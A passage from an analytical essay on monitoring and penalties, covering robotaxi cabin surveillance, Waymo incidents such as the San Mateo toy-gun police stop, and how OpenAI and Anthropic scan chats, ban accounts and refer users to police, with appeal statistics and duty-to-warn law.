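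A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and the member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass them. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reported that only four of the 27 had done so. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), from the Hungarian news site 444, lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten more had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had adopted parts of the directive, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not even published a draft.

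The European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can take late governments to the EU's highest court, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delaying a directive on whistle-blowers. Until the national laws are in force, most drivers in the EU who lose an account because of a false alarm will have to rely on Article 22, as the drivers in Amsterdam did.

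The directive protects people who work through an app but not its customers. A driver whom Uber suspends over a faked claim that a rider vomited in the car can demand written reasons and a human decision, but the directive gives no rights to the rider who paid the cleaning fee.

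## What monitoring has done in driverless taxis

A driverless taxi has no driver to monitor, so its cabin cameras record only passengers. Operators don't publish their recordings, support logs or fee records, which together would show how often passengers misbehave and how often staff accuse the wrong person. Outsiders have to rely on city officials, police departments, journalists, riders' own videos and a few interview studies, which give a better idea of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

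### Messes and rule-breaking

Accounts of how riders treat the cars conflict. The Waymo depot worker who spoke to Jalopnik described vomit and faeces, while a frequent rider in Los Angeles found the cars cleaner than most taxis. Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, found the same conflict in China. They interviewed 18 people who had ridden in robotaxis, nearly all of them with Baidu's Apollo Go. Several assumed that the cars were cleaner than cars with drivers, but the researchers took 22 rides and found rubbish and bad smells in several cars.

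All of these people could be right. Suppose 1% of rides end with a mess, and the next passenger always reports it. A depot serving 200 cars that each make 20 trips a day would clean up 40 messes a day, while someone who takes four rides a week would find one about twice a year. Neither the cleaner nor the rider can tell whether that rate is higher or lower than in cars with drivers, or whether the fees have changed it.

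There is even less evidence about smoking. Waymo and Tesla charge riders for smoking, but neither publishes how often it happens. One of Deng and He's interviewees was glad that robotaxis have no driver who might smoke.

Staff catch some rule-breaking as it happens. InsideEVs' *‘There Are 29 Cameras Inside And Outside The Car’* describes five friends squeezing into a Waymo on Halloween night, although the limit is four. The car pulls over, and a support worker tells them over the speakers that it has 29 cameras and that they need to "adjust" their numbers. InsideEVs notes that many human drivers would have let the fifth passenger stay. The cameras are mostly for driving, so the remark probably exaggerated how closely staff watch the cabin. A warning like this can work even if it is misleading, as with the dummy cameras on buses in the north of England.

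Cameras and named accounts don't deter everyone. *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo* (Ding, 2026) mentions a burglar who stole activewear from a San Francisco yoga studio in June 2026 and left in a Waymo. Such stories can't show how well the cameras work, because nobody reports on a rider who decides not to smoke because of the camera.

### Riders who fall asleep

Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo on what should have been a six-minute trip home from a birthday party. A remote worker tried repeatedly to wake him through the speakers and finally called 911. He woke to find Los Angeles firefighters at the door, nearly an hour after the trip had ended.

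Emergency calls about unresponsive passengers are so common in Austin, Texas, that police and firefighters refer to them as "sleepers", according to Transport Topics. The city recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there. If the remote worker can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, dispatchers treat the case as a possible heart attack. Roger Patterson, a commander in the local ambulance service, said only about 3% of the calls ended with a trip to hospital.

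That 3% shows how seldom an unresponsive passenger needed a hospital, not how accurate Waymo's monitoring is. Staff were presumably right in most cases that the passenger wasn't responding. The figure leaves out passengers whom the crew treated on the spot and emergencies that staff never noticed.

Staff who can't rule out a heart attack are right to call. A call is worthwhile when

chance of a real emergency × value of prompt help > cost of the call

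If there is a 3% chance that a rider needs help and sending a crew costs $1,000, the call is justified when prompt help is worth at least about $33,000 to the average person who needs it. It is worth far more than that to someone whose heart has stopped. Kasendar's case is more worrying because, if he had been seriously ill, help would have come nearly an hour after the trip ended.

But the public pays for the call, which also occupies crews whom somebody else may need. Kasendar paid only his original $8 fare, and the experience made him more likely to use Waymo. If the company had to pay $1,000 for each of the roughly 96 calls in Austin that didn't lead to a hospital trip, it would owe about $96,000. That would cover one person on call for about 12 hours a night over the same nine months, at the $29 an hour that a Waymo depot worker earned in San Francisco. This person could drive to the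 car and knock on the window, a check that a taxi driver makes at no extra charge.

Better sensors could also reduce the number of calls. Some cabin sensors can detect whether a passenger is breathing, which Austin's dispatchers want to know. Li and colleagues found that people were less worried about sensors that record physical signals than about cameras and microphones, although one former ride-hailing driver thought collecting biometric data went too far. To send fewer ambulances, an operator might therefore have to monitor its passengers' bodies more closely.

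It is unclear how common sleeping passengers are. Austin officials said that San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025, but San Francisco would not give any numbers to Bloomberg, which first reported the story. SEIU's *Appendix to Complaint* (2026), a set of exhibits in the trade union's case against Waymo, includes the company's statement to California's regulator that it provided tens of thousands of paid trips a day in the state. If 10,000 of those were in San Francisco on an average day in 2025, about one trip in 15,000 led to a call. That is rare for a rider, but 250 calls a year is nearly five a week for the city's crews. No comparable figure exists for ordinary taxis, because drivers wake most sleeping passengers themselves.

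### Reaching remote staff

Passengers who want help have to find out how to ask for it. During one of Deng and He's rides, the car began to drive abnormally slowly. The researcher panicked and couldn't find an emergency button. She eventually found a phone icon on the screen, and a remote safety driver took over and stopped the car. Nobody explained what had gone wrong. In cars run by another Chinese company, Pony.ai, the researchers found an SOS button above the front passenger seat, but nothing in the car explained it. A safety video told passengers to press a button to open the door in an emergency, while a sign on the door told them to pull the handle twice.

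Even simple automatic warnings did not always work. Some cars would not start until the passenger fastened the seat belt, but one repeatedly reminded the researcher to buckle up and then set off anyway. Apollo Go's cars can detect a forgotten item and play a reminder, but this doesn't help once the passenger has walked away.

Many cars can also need help from remote staff at the same time. During the San Francisco blackout in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent requests to Remote Assistance to confirm that it was safe to cross some junctions where the traffic lights had failed. Waymo told the regulator that from about 5 pm these requests far exceeded their usual volume. Staff took longer to answer, and some cars waited in the junctions. Between noon and 11 pm, Waymo's cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, not all of them because of the lights. More than 96% of the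 stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

Rider Support is a separate team, so a passenger who called for help that evening may not have had to wait. But any team that covers thousands of cars can be slowed down when many need help at once. Each taxi driver looks after one car, so one driver's problem doesn't make the others slower to respond. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars send fewer requests.

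### Asking riders their age

Waymo passengers had to be 18 to ride alone until the company launched teen accounts in Phoenix, which let 14- to 17-year-olds ride alone if a parent links the account. The company therefore needs to know whether someone riding on an adult account is an adult. Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Is Carding Passengers Mid-Ride* describes a TikTok user named Addi, whom a support worker interrupted during a trip to ask whether she was over 18 and whether she was the account holder. She said yes to both, and the ride continued. Seema Amble, a partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had the same experience. We Got This Covered, an entertainment website, reports that Waymo is still refining the system.

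These false alarms do the rider very little harm, because a person asks before anything else happens. An operator can tolerate low precision if the result is a short, mildly embarrassing conversation, but not if it is a fee. Waymo's age check is therefore a better model for its cleaning fees than the reverse.

A 16-year-old can pass the age check by lying. Suppose staff question 900 adults and 100 minors, and 60 of the minors lie. Staff would clear 960 riders, 60 of them wrongly. Waymo's records would suggest that 4% of its suspicions were correct, when the real figure was 10%. If the company then relaxed the system to avoid questioning adults, it would miss even more minors.

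In March 2026, the California council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and three of its local branches filed a complaint against Waymo with the CPUC over minors riding alone. Their exhibits include a *San Francisco Chronicle* article about parents who let teenagers ride without an adult. One mother cheerfully described how her daughter and some friends had taken a Waymo home from the Golden Gate Bridge when it started to rain. A camera is unlikely to deter a child whose parents approve of the trip.

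The exhibits also show that Uber and Lyft relied on drivers to enforce the same rule in 2016. Uber told the regulator that drivers could ask a young-looking rider's age and cancel the trip. It argued that checking every rider's ID would be intrusive and would exclude people without one, citing an estimate that up to 11% of US citizens had no government photo ID. Lyft's drivers asked riders their names and checked them against the app.

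A driver may be no better than a remote worker at guessing a stranger's age, but the driver could ask before setting off. Uber's plan also left drivers room for judgement. A driver who found a minor waiting alone at night in a bad area might reasonably decide to take them home and report the trip afterwards, and Uber said that it would count the report in the driver's favour. Waymo's staff face a harder choice if a rider admits halfway through the trip to being 15, because ending the ride might leave a child alone at the roadside.

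People can also disagree about why a teenager left the car. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* mentions a boy whom someone heard screaming for help. A police officer overheard him saying that the Waymo had told him to get out in the middle of the street. A Waymo spokesperson said that he had opened the door at 35 mph and tried to get out before the car stopped. The cabin video should show when the door opened, and Waymo should also have audio if a support worker spoke to him, but the public has not heard the evidence for either account.

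### The San Mateo stop

At about 2:10 pm on 6 July 2026, a Waymo representative called the police in San Mateo, south of San Francisco, about two passengers who seemed drunk and were shooting out of the car window. According to KTVU's *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns* (2026), Waymo described a black firearm that the passengers raised and lowered, passed back and forth and hid from people outside, and reported seeing it recoil.

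Waymo stopped the car in a shopping-centre car park. *Waymo calls San Mateo police on teens for drinking, shooting toy guns* (Phan, 2026) quotes the police spokesperson Jeanine Luna as saying that Waymo used "a ruse", telling the passengers that the car was having trouble so that officers could get into position. *Waymo calls cops on passengers, delivers them to Calif. police* (Petrow-Cohen, 2026) describes a video in which a police dog and at least five officers with their weapons raised approach the car. Phan reports that some of the officers had stun guns.

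The passengers were two 15-year-old boys. Officers found an open container of alcohol and a toy gun, apparently painted over, that fires soft gel beads called Orbeez. Nobody was hurt. The police released the boys to their parents without arresting them, and Luna told NPR that any charges would depend on the video from inside the car.

The software, Waymo's staff and the police each played a different part:

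| Step | Who took it | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the behaviour | Possibly software. Police said that Waymo's systems detected it | Luna also said she was not sure how Waymo found out, and Waymo did not answer reporters' questions |
| Deciding that the object was a firearm | Waymo's remote staff, one of whom was watching live | How good the picture was, and whether anyone considered a toy |
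| Calling the police | Waymo's remote staff | What the company's rules say about when to call |
| Stopping the car and inventing a fault | Waymo's remote staff | Whether the police asked them to |
| Approaching with weapons raised | Police | Whether they tried to check the report first |

The software may have had no part in the mistake. Even if it flagged the ride, the flag was justified, because two people drinking and shooting beads at the street is a real violation. The error came when a person reviewing the video mistook the bead shooter for a real gun. Human review is supposed to catch false alarms, but here it seems to have turned a minor incident into a report of an armed attack.

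The staff may have been watching without sound, because Waymo does not normally record cabin audio. A driver would have heard that the gun made no bang, and could have told the boys to stop. But a driver who thought the gun was real would have been in serious danger, and might also have called the police. Waymo's staff could watch from a safe distance and keep the police informed.

Besides calling the police or doing nothing, staff could have spoken to the boys over the speakers, as they had to the five friends on Halloween. A warning might have made the boys run or shoot if the gun had been real, which is presumably why staff used a ruse instead. But the ruse makes sense only if staff were right about the gun.

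Luna defended the stop as "wholly appropriate" because officers had a report of someone firing a gun from a moving vehicle. She also pointed out that the boys could have got out before the police arrived, and Ding reports that the doors were unlocked. But Waymo told California's regulator that it instructs riders to stay seated with their belts fastened when a car can't continue, although they may leave if they think it best. The boys' decision to stay is therefore weak evidence that they were content to wait. The ruse may also make other riders less willing to believe a support worker who truthfully says the car has broken down.

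In both San Mateo and Austin, a remote worker could see that something was wrong but couldn't rule out the worst explanation, so the responders had to prepare for it. This wasted an ambulance crew's time in Austin and put two children in front of armed police in San Mateo.

The police joked about the case on Facebook, asking parents whether they knew where their teenagers were and adding that Waymo did. One commenter accused Waymo of "snitching", while a local resident told Phan that she liked how protective the company had been. Raicu, the internet-ethics specialist, told NPR that the post might make passengers wonder what triggers a call to the police. Waymo has not published what triggers such a call.

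### Police and the footage

Waymo contacted police in the San Mateo case, but in most of the other known cases police approached Waymo. In April 2025, Los Angeles police used a warrant to get a Waymo car's video of a hit-and-run, then released it to help identify the driver who fled. Guessing Headlights reports that police in San Francisco, Los Angeles and parts of Arizona have asked for footage in investigations ranging from hit-and-runs to homicides.

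At least nine warrants are known, but there may be more, because courts often forbid the company to talk about them. The count also doesn't separate warrants for video of the street from those for video of the cabin. The distinction matters because the driver in the Los Angeles case was not a customer and had accepted no privacy policy. In 2025, people protesting against immigration raids in Los Angeles vandalised Waymos, apparently because they feared that police would use the cars' video, though NPR found no evidence that police did.

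Google's transparency report does not show how many government requests for user information involve Waymo. Google received nearly 290,000 such requests in the first half of 2025 and disclosed some information in more than 80% of cases. People sometimes quote these figures in stories about robotaxis, but they cover all of Google's platforms as well as Waymo, whose share could be a few dozen or a few thousand. Waymo could settle the question by publishing its own count, divided into cabin and street video and into warrants and referrals.

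Waymo says it rejects police requests that have no valid legal basis, such as a warrant or court order, and its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has said it may also fight overly broad requests. However, Waymo can also choose to share information itself. Its privacy policy lets it disclose personal information to protect the safety or property of Waymo, its customers or others, as far as the law allows. In San Mateo, Waymo described the passengers' behaviour to the police as it happened, and the police asked for the recording afterwards.

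In the European Union, a company that relies on its own "legitimate interests" to use personal data must weigh them against the customer's. According to its policy, Waymo doesn't have to do this in Britain when it uses data to prevent, detect or investigate a crime, because British law treats that as a "recognised" interest.

### Training and advertising

In April 2025, the security researcher Jane Manchun Wong found an unreleased privacy page in Waymo's app that said the company might use interior camera data linked to a rider's identity to train generative AI models. According to PYMNTS's *Waymo Denies Plan to Use Robotaxis’ Interior Cameras to Personalize Ads*, the page also said Waymo might share data to tailor "products, services, ads, and offers" to riders' interests, and that riders could opt out.

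The Verge's report, *Waymo*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the page contained "placeholder text" that misdescribed the feature. Waymo told both The Verge and Gizmodo that it had no plans for targeted advertising and that riders would be able to opt out of training.

Waymo updated its privacy policy on 25 August 2026, sixteen months later. The choices listed near the top include deleting the account and limiting location tracking, but not opting out of training, although the app may offer that separately. The policy allows Waymo to use information to develop and improve its products. The section for European riders explicitly includes information from cameras and microphones, with the rider's consent only where the law requires it.

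The wording on advertising is less clear. Waymo says in *Do not sell or share my data* that it may disclose personal information to third parties for advertising unless the rider opts out. The policy limits what it may "sell" or "share" with advertising partners to identifiers, such as an email address, and records of online activity, which would exclude video. But the policy also lists the information Waymo collects, including cabin video, and then says that Waymo draws inferences from the information it collects and uses them to personalise what riders see, including any ads. On a strict reading, Waymo could work out from the video that a rider has a baby and show her an advertisement for pushchairs, without giving the video to anyone.

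Nothing suggests that Waymo does this, and the examples it gives of inferences are about destinations. The company could remove the doubt by saying that it never uses cabin video for advertising. Saying that it has no plans to do so is a weaker promise, because plans can change.

Waymo may also tell an employer that pays for a trip who travelled, when, and where the trip began and ended. Parents who manage a teen account may see the trip as it happens, along with any incidents. The prospect of a parent finding out may deter a 15-year-old more than the cleaning fee does.

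### What riders think of the cameras

The best evidence of how actual robotaxi passengers feel about monitoring comes from Deng and He, who interviewed 18 of them for about an hour each in October and November 2025. Most were indifferent to the cameras. One thought there was no privacy left to lose, and another thought passengers' lives were too boring for anyone to watch. The passengers worried more about leaks than about being recorded, and accepted cameras that caught people smoking or helped to find lost property.

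Many also felt freer without a driver. One interviewee said a ride-hailing car belongs to its driver, whereas in a robotaxi "I can say whatever I want inside". Another saw the cameras as less intrusive than a person sitting in front. Yet one passenger believed the camera was only for calls and recorded nothing, which supports Raicu's remark that an empty car feels private.

In Schlund and Zitek's experiments, people disliked software monitoring more than human monitoring, but these riders seem to feel the opposite. This is probably because the software in the experiments was judging people's work, while the riders didn't think anyone was judging them. If so, riders could stop tolerating the monitoring the first time they are wrongly charged a fee.

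Li and colleagues asked a different group about sensors in cars generally. Four of their 18 interviewees said they had worn face masks in ride-hailing cars with cabin cameras. Some interviewees worried less on short trips, because it is easy to avoid private phone calls for ten minutes. Seven saw recordings as useful evidence in disputes. One had worked as a ride-hailing driver, and a passenger had complained about arriving late after he refused to make an illegal U-turn. The company did not penalise him, because an audio recording supported his account.

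Both studies are small, and none of their participants was older than 34. Deng and He also interviewed only people who had chosen to take a robotaxi, so their study leaves out anyone who avoids robotaxis because of the cameras. A Pew Research Center poll that NPR cited in July 2026 found that 5% of Americans had ridden in a driverless car and 71% would feel uncomfortable in one. Most of that 71% may be afraid of a crash rather than bothered by the cameras. To find out how many object to the cameras, a pollster would have to ask about the same car with and without them.

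## When AI services monitor and punish their own users

Waymo's remote staff can usually see passengers but not hear them. Companies that run AI chat services receive every word their customers type but see nothing else. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, scan conversations for rule-breaking. Their penalties range from warning users to reporting them to the police.

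People used to say some of these things to another person. A librarian might get an odd question about poisons, and a therapist might hear a patient describe a plan to kill someone. Both had to judge whether they were hearing curiosity, anger or a real threat, but they could see the person's face and dealt with a few people a day. OpenAI has to make the same judgment for hundreds of millions of customers.

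### From a message to a penalty

The chatbot is the first safeguard. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for instructions or planning help that someone could use to commit violence, while still answering neutral questions about violence. A refusal is not really a penalty, because the customer keeps the account and can ask about something else.

Separate software checks the conversation as well. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers among OpenAI's tools, along with blocklists and hash-matching. Classifiers sort text or behaviour into categories such as "possible threat", while hash-matching turns a file into a short code and compares it with the codes of known illegal images. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), its classifiers are Claude models, each prompted or specially trained to spot one type of violation. Several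 can run at once, so while one copy of Claude answers the customer, others may be checking the same conversation.

At OpenAI, trained staff then assess what the software flags. They look at the surrounding conversation and the customer's behaviour over time, because software can detect a worrying signal but miss what the person meant. They may dismiss the flag, ban the account or refer the case for deeper investigation. That investigation uses structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

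OpenAI does not report self-harm to the police, according to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article about the first known arrests that followed a report by an AI service. ChatGPT instead shows crisis lines and urges the customer to talk to someone they trust. If staff see signs of acute distress in a teenager's account, they may alert a parent whose account is linked to it.

OpenAI announced two milder penalties on 30 October 2026 in a post called *Community safety report and new protections for teens*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) quotes the company saying that ChatGPT "will be able to automatically end the chat" if someone seems to be fixating on violence. If that happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account.

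| Outcome | When it happens | What a mistake costs the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Anthropic believes the customer's prompts break its rules | Some worry |
| Ended chat | ChatGPT detects signs of a fixation on violence | The conversation, and any help it was giving |
| Paused account | ChatGPT has ended several chats for that reason | The service for a time |
| Ban | The company finds a serious or repeated violation, or another breach of its terms | The service, and any work that depends on it |
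| Police referral | OpenAI's staff see an imminent and credible risk to others | A police visit or an arrest |

Some of these penalties also affect people who did nothing wrong. Anthropic can put a whole organisation on hold because of "unusual activity", and members whose accounts are in good standing have to ask for a review. Businesses that build Claude into their software get warnings based on violations across their entire account, so one customer can cause a warning for the whole account.

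Anthropic also refers users to the police. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, who allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Software flagged the conversations and an employee read them. Anthropic judged the threat credible and told the local police, who arrested her. She faces a felony charge of making a written threat. According to the sheriff, she admitted to using Claude like a "diary". She seems not to have realised that anyone at Anthropic could read it, much as some Waymo riders forget the camera.

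### Eleven million bans

Anthropic publishes more data on its bans than any robotaxi company does on its fees (Anthropic, 2026). It banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. In the second half of 2025, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. Anthropic (2025), from February, and Anthropic (2025), from August, extend the data back to 2024. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the other three.

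| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

The latest reversal rate is 42,000 ÷ 398,000, or 10.6%, up from 3.3% six months earlier. It does not follow that Anthropic wrongly bans one customer in ten or that its error rate has tripled.

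More than 96% of the people who lost an account never appealed, and the published figures contain no information about whether those bans were right. If Anthropic decided every appeal correctly, at least 42,000 of the 11.4 million bans were wrong, which is 0.4%. At the other extreme, the only bans known to be right are the 356,000 that it upheld, so up to 97% could be wrong. The truth is surely much nearer the bottom of that range, but how near depends on how much likelier a wrongly banned customer is to appeal than a rightly banned one. All three rows of this table fit the published totals exactly:

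| If this share of bans was wrong | Number of wrong bans | Share of wrongly banned customers who appealed | Share of rightly banned customers who appealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 57,000 | 74% | 3.1% |
| 2% | 228,000 | 18% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 1,140,000 | 3.7% | 3.5% |

The bottom row requires innocent and guilty customers to appeal at almost the same rate, which is hard to believe. Someone who opened 500 accounts to send spam will not appeal for each one, whereas a customer who uses Claude every day for work has a strong reason to appeal. The top row is not very plausible either, because many casual users would open an account with another company instead of appealing. Around 2% is therefore a reasonable figure, but only a guess. At this scale, it would mean more than 200,000 people.

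Anthropic's help page also lists several grounds for a ban, including repeated violations of its usage policy, signing up from a country it does not serve and other breaches of its terms. A customer banned for living in the wrong country may have done nothing harmful, and someone whom the software wrongly placed abroad can probably prove the mistake more easily than someone whose novel it mistook for a threat. If most of the extra ten million bans came from checks on location or sign-ups, the reversal rate could triple without any change in how accurately the classifiers judge conversations. Anthropic does not break down its bans by ground. Its two reports from 2025 mention only the usage policy, while the later ones add its commercial and consumer terms and its list of supported regions, so the four rows may not count the same thing.

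Anthropic warns customers that its replies are taking longer than usual. If thousands of appeals from the first half of 2026 were still undecided in July, the success rate among decided appeals was higher than 10.6%.

Customers appealed about as often as before, 35 times per 1,000 bans compared with 36, but Anthropic overturned 3.7 of every 1,000 bans, up from 1.2. Either more of the bans were wrong, more were of a kind that customers could disprove, or the people deciding appeals had become more lenient.

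Software probably made most of these decisions by itself. There were about 63,000 bans a day, and spending one minute on each would fill about 130 eight-hour shifts every day. Anthropic could resolve much of the uncertainty by having staff recheck 2,000 randomly chosen bans and publishing the results for each ground for banning. If a tenth of those bans were wrong, the estimated error rate would be accurate to within about 1.3 percentage points.

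Anthropic has less to gain from a wrongful penalty than Hertz, because it loses a customer instead of collecting a fee. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), the company told American investors that customers who broke its rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That gives it a reason to be careful with large customers and may tempt it to be lenient with them. It has much less reason to worry about wrongly banning someone who pays nothing.

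### Tumbler Ridge

Appeals can reveal only penalties that a company should not have imposed, because nobody appeals when the company fails to act. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada, and it emerged that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's minister for artificial intelligence in a letter that the company's automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers. The reviewers banned the account but did not report it to the police because they did not see "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral at the time.

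After the police released the shooter's name, OpenAI discovered a second account, which its system for finding people who return after a ban for violence had missed. O'Leary did not describe the contents of either account. Wilkins writes that the shooter relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the attack. This claim is compatible with what the reviewers saw in June if the planning came later or took place on the second account.

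OpenAI's classifier correctly flagged this case and the case reached human reviewers, but they judged the danger, which was real, too vague to report. In San Mateo, Waymo's staff mistook a toy for a gun and reported it. Both companies relied on human judgement to correct the software, and their staff had to judge a stranger from a distance.

The ban may even have made things worse by reducing what OpenAI could see. While the first account was open, the software could have flagged later conversations, and a reviewer could have noticed that they were becoming more specific. After it was closed, the customer continued where OpenAI was not monitoring. Putting a troublemaker off a bus protects the other passengers, but a chat service has no other passengers, so a ban by itself mainly stops the company's own product from helping.

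Nobody knows whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have saved the eight people. Officers might have found weapons, or they might have found no crime and left. The attack came eight months after the ban, so it was also reasonable for a reviewer to think that no attack was imminent.

Companies normally learn about missed cases only after someone has come to harm, but outsiders can look for them by posing as customers. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, describes a test of more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alerts reached the parents' accounts. OpenAI had said that it alerts parents only in rare cases, when it detects possible signs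 of acute distress, and its systems may need a longer history than a new account provides. This kind of test can measure how often the system fails to send an alert when it should, but not how often it raises false alarms, because every tester was playing someone in trouble.

### Looser criteria, more referrals

OpenAI had changed its rules by the time O'Leary wrote to the minister. Reviewers no longer need to see a target, a means and a time for the planned violence before they refer a case. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. In the letter, O'Leary dated the change to "several months" before February, so it may have come before the shooting, and did not mention anyone checking old bans against the new rules.

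A lower threshold catches more real plans and sends the police to more people who would never have hurt anyone. The trade-off is easy to write down. Let p be the chance that a customer will attack someone unless the police step in, B the harm that stepping in would prevent, and C the harm done by a needless police visit. Referring the customer is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (B + C)

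If a company thinks that a preventable killing is 99 times as bad as a needless visit, it should refer anyone whose chance of attacking is above 1%. For customers right at that threshold, 99 of every 100 visits will be needless, and the policy will still be correct given how the company weighs the two harms. The right threshold therefore depends on how bad a needless visit is. A polite conversation at the front door is a small harm, but the San Mateo teenagers faced officers with their weapons raised.

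OpenAI said in its October post that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, and that they were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI did not give the number for any earlier quarter, the countries involved, or how many cases led to an arrest. Two hundred is a tiny fraction of its customers, but without outcomes we can't tell whether 90% or 5% of the referrals identified a real threat, and violence is rare enough that the lower figure is plausible.

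OpenAI approaches the police fairly often. Its *Trust & transparency* records 146 government requests for the content of conversations in the first half of 2026, 28 emergency requests and 620 requests for other data. That is about 73 content requests a quarter, whereas OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter. In most of the known Waymo cases, by contrast, the police asked the company for video.

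OpenAI linked to two news stories as examples of referrals that had helped. In one, Brazilian police arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty. If the dates are right, police detained him around 20 June, so this referral was not one of the 200.

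After his girlfriend left him in March 2026, Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst at Goldman Sachs in Florida, told ChatGPT that he would kill her by the end of the month. He described a plan to wait outside her gym with flowers, and to shoot her and then himself if she refused to take him back. OpenAI's software flagged the conversations, its reviewers read them, and the company reported him to the FBI, which passed two months of his messages to the county sheriff's office in May. According to iFeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which draws on a USA Today report, officers went to check that the woman was safe and learned that he had been harassing her with calls and messages from a series of temporary numbers, and that she had kept screenshots.

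The analyst pleaded guilty in August to aggravated stalking, making written threats and unlawful use of a communications device. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans* (2026) reports a sentence of eight years' probation. The judge withheld adjudication, which in Florida means he was sentenced without a formal conviction. He has to wear an electronic monitor for the first two years, and he may not contact the woman or own a gun.

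This is about as good as a referral gets, because the plan was detailed, the woman did not know about it, and her screenshots gave detectives evidence that did not come from a chatbot. Its speed was less impressive. Asiae's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* dates the threat to March, while Huxiu places it in May. If Asiae is right, the month Zhou had set as his deadline had ended well before the sheriff's office heard about him.

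In both the Florida and Brazilian cases, the police reportedly received only the customer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The farmer's lawyer has made this part of the defence, and the argument has some merit, because "I would use the gun" reads differently after "How does your character take revenge?" than after "How are you feeling today?" A deputy who read Zhou's messages thought they showed rehearsal and planning even without ChatGPT's side of the conversation, but less explicit cases may depend on the replies.

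### The duty to warn

Therapists have argued over the same problem since the 1970s. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained him and let him go. Nobody warned her or her parents, and two months later he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Warning the victim or calling the police may be enough. Many other American states later adopted a similar duty, while some only permit therapists to warn.

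AI companies have no clear equivalent duty. According to Huxiu, the Stored Communications Act, the US law that governs when online services may hand over customers' data, allows them to disclose messages in an emergency but doesn't require it. The law also sets no standard for what counts as a credible threat, so OpenAI wrote its own threshold and changed it when it saw fit.

People who want companies to have a legal duty to warn can argue that the Tarasoff ruling applies even more strongly to AI companies than to therapists. A therapist has to break a confidence to warn someone, but OpenAI's software already scans the messages, and once a reviewer has read a murder plan, the customer has lost most of the privacy at stake. Keeping quiet at that point protects the customer from the consequences and leaves the victim exposed. Zhou's former girlfriend had no other way to find out what he was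 telling ChatGPT. A legal duty would also replace each company's private threshold with a public one that a court could examine.

Opponents have three main worries, and the dissenting judges in Tarasoff raised two of them. The first is that people will stop seeking help if they think their words may reach the police. Huxiu raises the same fear about ChatGPT, that monitoring leads customers to censor themselves and so hides the people who most need help. Penney found that people read fewer Wikipedia articles about terrorism after the Snowden leaks, which makes this fear believable, though reading an encyclopedia is very different from confessing a violent urge.

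The second worry is that nobody predicts violence well. Therapists get it wrong even with training and weeks of conversation with a patient, while OpenAI's reviewers have only the text of some chats with a person they will never meet. A legal duty to report could make this worse. If courts can punish a company for failing to report a user but not for reporting one, the company will report anyone who seems slightly alarming.

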